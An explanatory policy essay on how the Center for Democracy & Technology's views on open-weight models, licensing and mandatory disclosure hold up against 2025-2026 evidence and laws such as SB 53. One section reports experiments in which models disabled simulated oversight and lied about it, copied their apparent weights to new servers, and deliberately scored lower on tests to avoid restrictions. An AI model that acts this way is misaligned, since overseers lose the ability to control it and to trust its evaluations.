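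The argument that practical obstacles matter more has held up better, at least for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, with or without AI. They estimated that AI made the novices 1.42 times as successful, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62. This is another null result that cannot rule out a large effect, since AI might have more than doubled the success rate.

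Experts may be the greater worry. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD biologists who used the model to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans made with the model were not fully workable. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

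CDT was also right to warn about small specialized models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3 percent of 375 such tools. Restricting general-purpose models would leave these tools available, which supports CDT's case for controls on laboratories and suppliers. It also means the danger is wider than the 2024 debate about chatbots suggested.

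The term "under-evidenced" no longer fits the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion, reported in November 2025, in which the attacker used AI to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. Google's AI agent Big Sleep has found a critical flaw in a database program that many organizations use. It is still unknown how much AI has increased the number of attacks, since an apparent increase may partly reflect better detection.

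CDT was right to expect that defenders would benefit, since a tool like Big Sleep can help a program's owner repair a flaw before attackers find it. But closed models have an advantage here because some developers restrict certain products in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity to vetted organizations. This can give defenders a head start that publishing the weights would remove. Defenders need that time because, as Bengio and colleagues note, organizations in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI security tools whose reliability they can't check, a problem attackers don't have.

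Open models also make misuse harder to notice. In the 2025 intrusion, the company that had developed the AI reported what the attacker did with it, but an attacker with a capable open model can run it offline, where no company can see or block the activity. Researchers have tried to design open models that lack dangerous knowledge and stay that way when someone retrains them, but so far have struggled to do this reliably. CDT's test was meant to detect this kind of added risk, though nobody has measured how large it is.

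The type of evidence has changed most for emergent risks, where by early 2026 researchers no longer had to rely on philosophical argument. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. They also judge that models could not yet operate on their own for long enough, or reliably enough, to escape human control.

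In at least one experiment, a model with access to new servers copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights onto those servers. Models could not yet reliably complete some of the steps needed to do this in real conditions, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. But they were improving quickly. The length of the tasks they could carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

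These experiments are relevant to CDT's demand for proof that models might evade human control, because deceiving people and self-copying are two of the behaviors CDT had listed. The concern is no longer merely an extrapolation about hypothetical minds, now that actual models have shown such behavior. Researchers arranged the situations, and in one case told models to reach a goal "at all costs," so the results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. They also don't answer CDT's question about physical assets, and they have little bearing on whether companies should publish weights.

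Better evidence may also become harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and that some have deliberately scored lower after learning that a high score would restrict their use. Even if a company honestly disclosed all its test results, as CDT asked in 2025, regulators could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

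## Licensing, open models and mandatory disclosure

In 2023 some senators and AI executives proposed requiring developers to get government permission before releasing powerful models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, released a legislative framework. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents, and the body could audit it.

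The main argument for licensing is that penalties after a disaster come too late. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must show that its model is safe enough, whereas under ordinary law the government must show that it is dangerous. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which CDT later quoted, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators should assume the next generation of models might have dangerous abilities, because nobody could reliably predict which models would.

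CDT does not appear to have taken a position on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework or on licensing in general. Six weeks after the senators released the framework, Givens (2023) asked a Senate forum to write audits and impact assessments into law and warned against letting companies "self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards" (*Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*). She also wanted legislation on the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models, but she neither supported nor opposed licensing.

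CDT addressed licensing most clearly in its March 2024 filing on open-weight models, where it wrote that courts would probably treat a license to publish a model's weights as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The filing did not cover licenses to train a model or to sell access to a closed one. A year later, in comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) wrote that the evidence did not warrant restrictions on open models "at this time." It asked the administration to exempt open models from any export limits the administration thought necessary, but did not ask for the same exemption for closed models.

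CDT's principles suggest that it would accept a license for a particular high-risk use more readily than one for a general-purpose model, though it has not said so. In 2024 it argued that the government has more legal authority over specific uses, such as hiring or lending, and that enforcement may work better there. It also noted that experts had not settled what an AI audit should test for, which would make it hard for an agency to refuse a license, since it would have no test it trusts.

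### Economic power and outside scrutiny

CDT opposes broad restrictions on open models partly because it fears that a few companies will control all the capable models. Few companies can afford to train one. Businesses that build on a closed model depend on its owner's prices and terms, and they told CDT that frequent changes to closed models made it hard to keep their own products stable. If they customize a closed model through the owner's service, they can't take that work to a competitor. They can move an open model between hosts or run it on their own machines, which also keeps their data private.

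The concern is cultural as well as economic, because a handful of companies could decide what knowledge and expression their models allow. CDT also warned of "algorithmic monoculture," in which many organizations rely on the same system. If every large employer in a city screens applicants with the same model, an error in the model may cause all of them to reject the same person.

Open models are only a partial remedy for this. CDT acknowledged that Google had used open-source software for phones and browsers to increase its power, and several of the open models CDT praised came from Google and Meta. A popular open model can also spread the same mistakes as a popular closed one. But businesses have more bargaining power when they can switch to an open model.

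Licensing could make concentration worse, because a large company can pay for lawyers and wait months for approval more easily than a university laboratory can. A law could limit this effect by covering only the most expensive models. Small companies that build on those models would still lose access to any model whose weights the agency did not allow developers to publish.

CDT's second argument is that outsiders can examine open models more thoroughly. Auditors of a closed model usually see only its answers, but with access to the weights they can also study how the model produces them. CDT cited research in which language models showed little overt racism but gave different judgments about people who wrote in African American English. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants who used the dialect. The researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4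 because it was closed.

This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to a model's weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. A company can let qualified auditors inspect the weights without releasing them to everyone, and a licensing law could require it to do so. If the company publishes the weights, though, it can't choose its critics. CDT pointed out that AI companies had blocked research that could reveal harms, so access that depends on their goodwill may not last.

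In 2025, just after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, CDT added the argument that American restrictions would lead companies to build on foreign models instead. It warned that some Chinese models repeated government talking points and might contain hidden security flaws. This is a good reason for the United States not to restrict open models on its own, but it would not count against an agreement that also bound China.

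### The First Amendment argument

CDT's constitutional objection starts from court cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software on the internet as exporting it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the software's source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. CDT argued that the same reasoning probably covers the code in an open model and may cover its weights.

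Weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that no human can read, and the judges in the encryption cases had thought it important that some people could read code. CDT conceded that this difference might matter, but said weights are arguably more expressive than encryption code, since software can use them to generate an enormous range of text and images that people have a right to receive.

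The precedents are weaker than CDT suggested. It quoted at length from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, in which another appeals court compared the export rules to licensing mathematicians' equations. But that court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, as CDT noted in a footnote. CDT also described *Junger* as a ruling against the government. The court in that case rejected the claim that code is not speech, but it sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

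Even under CDT's reading, a carefully drafted license might survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a state could require filmmakers to submit films to a censor only under strict procedural safeguards. CDT's equivalents for AI were clear and objective criteria, a deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. It thought that a license without these would almost certainly fail, and that restrictions on commercial publishers would be easier to defend than restrictions on everyone.

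The government would still need evidence. CDT quoted *Junger* for the rule that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural," and that the regulation must actually reduce them. This requirement connects the constitutional objection to CDT's demand for proof of marginal risk, and it means the objection weakens as evidence accumulates. A government defending limits on models that help hackers would have much stronger evidence in court in 2026 than in 2024, though it would still have to explain why a narrower measure would not work.

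Disclosure rules also raise a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. CDT considered such rules easier to defend than licensing, especially where they require commercial developers to disclose facts about how a model works. Rules about which opinions or hateful statements a model may produce are more vulnerable. CDT also advised that a duty to report to a regulator is more likely to survive than a duty to tell the public.

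That last point is a difficulty for CDT, whose main request to California a year later was for public disclosure. CDT did warn California of the risk, citing *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which an appeals court found that parts of a California law on social media companies' content policies probably violated the First Amendment.

### What CDT wants developers to disclose

When CDT commented on California's draft report on frontier models in April 2025, most of what the public knew about these models came from disclosures that companies had voluntarily committed to make. CDT called these commitments "inherently unstable" because a company can drop them when its business interests change. It cited a report that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish information about each significant new model. Companies also test for the same danger in different ways, so outsiders can't easily compare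 the results.

CDT had viewed voluntary commitments more favorably a year before, when it commended the Biden administration for securing them. A month before the California comments, it had also asked the Trump administration to promote voluntary standards for open models. The requests are compatible if CDT wants experts to develop standards voluntarily and the law to require disclosure, but it has not explained how the two would work together.

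A legal duty to disclose can also fail. CDT warned of "transparency-washing," in which companies publish token information that is no burden to them and makes nobody accountable. Vague demands also use up political attention that could go to a better proposal, so CDT made specific ones.

Developers would describe their technical safeguards and how they make decisions, including how they judge whether a safeguard works, who or what determines that a model is safe enough to release, and what they will do if something goes wrong. If they described only the safeguards, a reader may learn that a filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests but not why the company thought that was enough.

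CDT also wanted test results detailed enough for independent experts to replicate. A company that reports only that a model's risk is "medium" gives those experts nothing to check, and even a company acting in good faith can run a flawed test. CDT cited the research group Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics benchmark, which produced substantially different results from OpenAI's own. Publication may also improve testing, because companies that must disclose which tests they skipped have a reason to run them.

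Developers and the contractors they pay both have reasons to find a model acceptable, a conflict of interest that outside assessment before release would address. The California draft proposed legal protection for independent researchers but left out third-party assessments before release. CDT asked the state to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified assessors early access "where warranted." This request is much weaker than a ban on releasing models that no outsider has assessed.

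CDT suggested reports at fixed intervals as well as with major releases, which would reveal gradual changes. Companies often publish a report with a major new model and then update the model many times. Each update may be too small to justify a report, even though together they change what the model can do.

CDT supported incident reporting, because tests before release can't show everything people will do with a model. It wanted researchers to have access to data on how people use AI, and argued that companies could provide this without violating users' privacy.

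### What California required

California passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, five months after CDT's comments. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, that bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. It would also have given developers a duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harms, which supporters considered fair because developers are best placed to prevent them, according to Communications of the ACM. After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose draft CDT reviewed.

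SB 53 put that group's recommendations into law. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) called the law's approach "very light-touch." According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

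| CDT's request in April 2025 | What SB 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain safeguards and internal decisions | A public framework covering both | Mostly met |
| Publish test results that experts can replicate | Summaries of risk assessments, with redactions allowed | Not met |
| Encourage outside assessment before release | A statement of how far outsiders took part, which can be "not at all" | Barely met |
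| Report at regular intervals | A yearly review of the framework, and reports on new or substantially changed models | Partly met |
| Report incidents | Reports to the state of critical safety incidents | Met for the gravest incidents |

California therefore adopted the requests for companies to describe their work but mostly left out those that would let someone else check it. It also limited the main duties to catastrophic risk. A developer must report an incident in which it loses control of a model and someone dies, but it need not report that its model discriminates against job applicants. The yearly review also doesn't solve the problem of small updates, because it covers the company's procedures and not each model's current abilities.

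The law still adds reporting duties and fines to voluntary promises. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that large developers must also report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. A company can be fined for breaking its published framework, which makes it harder to abandon the framework when a competitor gets ahead.

New York's RAISE Act now largely matches California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, describe the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws can stop companies from doing less than they do now, but they probably won't reveal much that companies weren't already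 willing to publish.

CDT does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its praise for the California draft is not an endorsement of the bill that followed, and its 2024 objection to licensing is weak evidence of its view on SB 1047, because that bill did not require a license.

### Federal preemption

CDT has been much clearer about whether Congress should override state AI laws. In 2025 it campaigned against a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. CDT's Travis Hall attacked the proposal in a May 20 article, "Throw the AI Regulations Ban Out With the Byrd Bath Water," which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cited in a report on preemption. The title refers to the Byrd rule, which restricts what senators can put in a budget bill.

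CDT objected to the moratorium mainly because Congress had passed no comprehensive protections to replace the state laws. In a letter described in a CDT newsletter, CDT and more than 50 other groups warned that the moratorium could even prevent states from enforcing their civil rights laws. *CDT’s Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that CDT and more than 140 groups wrote to the Senate's leaders after senators revised the proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

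In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set federal transparency rules for the largest developers. In exchange, it would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. States could still regulate how people use AI. That distinction might seem to suit CDT, which prefers rules for particular uses.

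However, development and use may be hard to separate. More than 100 organizations argued in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* that a company often has to change how it trains a model to change what the model does. If a state forbids lenders' algorithms to discriminate, for instance, a company could claim that the state is regulating development. Even if the company eventually lost, the litigation could make enforcement too expensive for a state attorney general.

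In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption. The two representatives have since introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, according to Fortune (2026).

The letter against the draft does not list CDT as a signatory, and CDT does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft or its successor. Its 2025 objection to the earlier moratorium would not automatically apply to either, because that moratorium offered no federal rules in return.

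### Vetting and self-policing in 2026

The debate over whether developers should need permission before releasing a model resumed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock says the model's unprecedented hacking abilities changed the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk. In early June, the president signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

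A developer in a hurry can refuse voluntary review, whereas mandatory vetting would cover every developer and let the government stop a release. The groups that wrote against the Great American AI Act complained that even its transparency rules would not "keep a dangerous product off the market." The case against mandatory vetting is that officials might rely on poor tests, or use their power to punish a company whose models produce output they dislike. CDT warned of a milder version of the second danger in 2024, when it said that requiring developers to notify the government before publishing an open model would give officials a chance to pressure them.

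Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group argues that these actions amounted to a de facto system of federal control.

Such a system lets officials delay a product, which is the main disadvantage of licensing, but lacks the safeguards that a licensing law could provide. Congress had not told officials what standard to apply, how quickly to decide or how a company could appeal. CDT said in 2024 that any license for open models would need rules on all three. A law that required vetting but set such limits would probably be better for developers and the public than informal requests. CDT does not appear to have commented on the June restrictions or on the voluntary reviews.

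The administration turned to self-regulation on September 29, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with four voluntary steps. It left open the possibility of later regulation, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised independent audits and "robust internal controls."

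On paper, the accord's promise of independent audits goes further than SB 53, which lets a developer release a model that no outsider has examined. But the accord is voluntary, while California can fine a company that violates its own framework. CDT does not appear to have commented on the accord, though in 2026 it published general advice on designing outside assessments.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, so the companies will choose their auditors before the deadline for the standards those auditors may have to apply.
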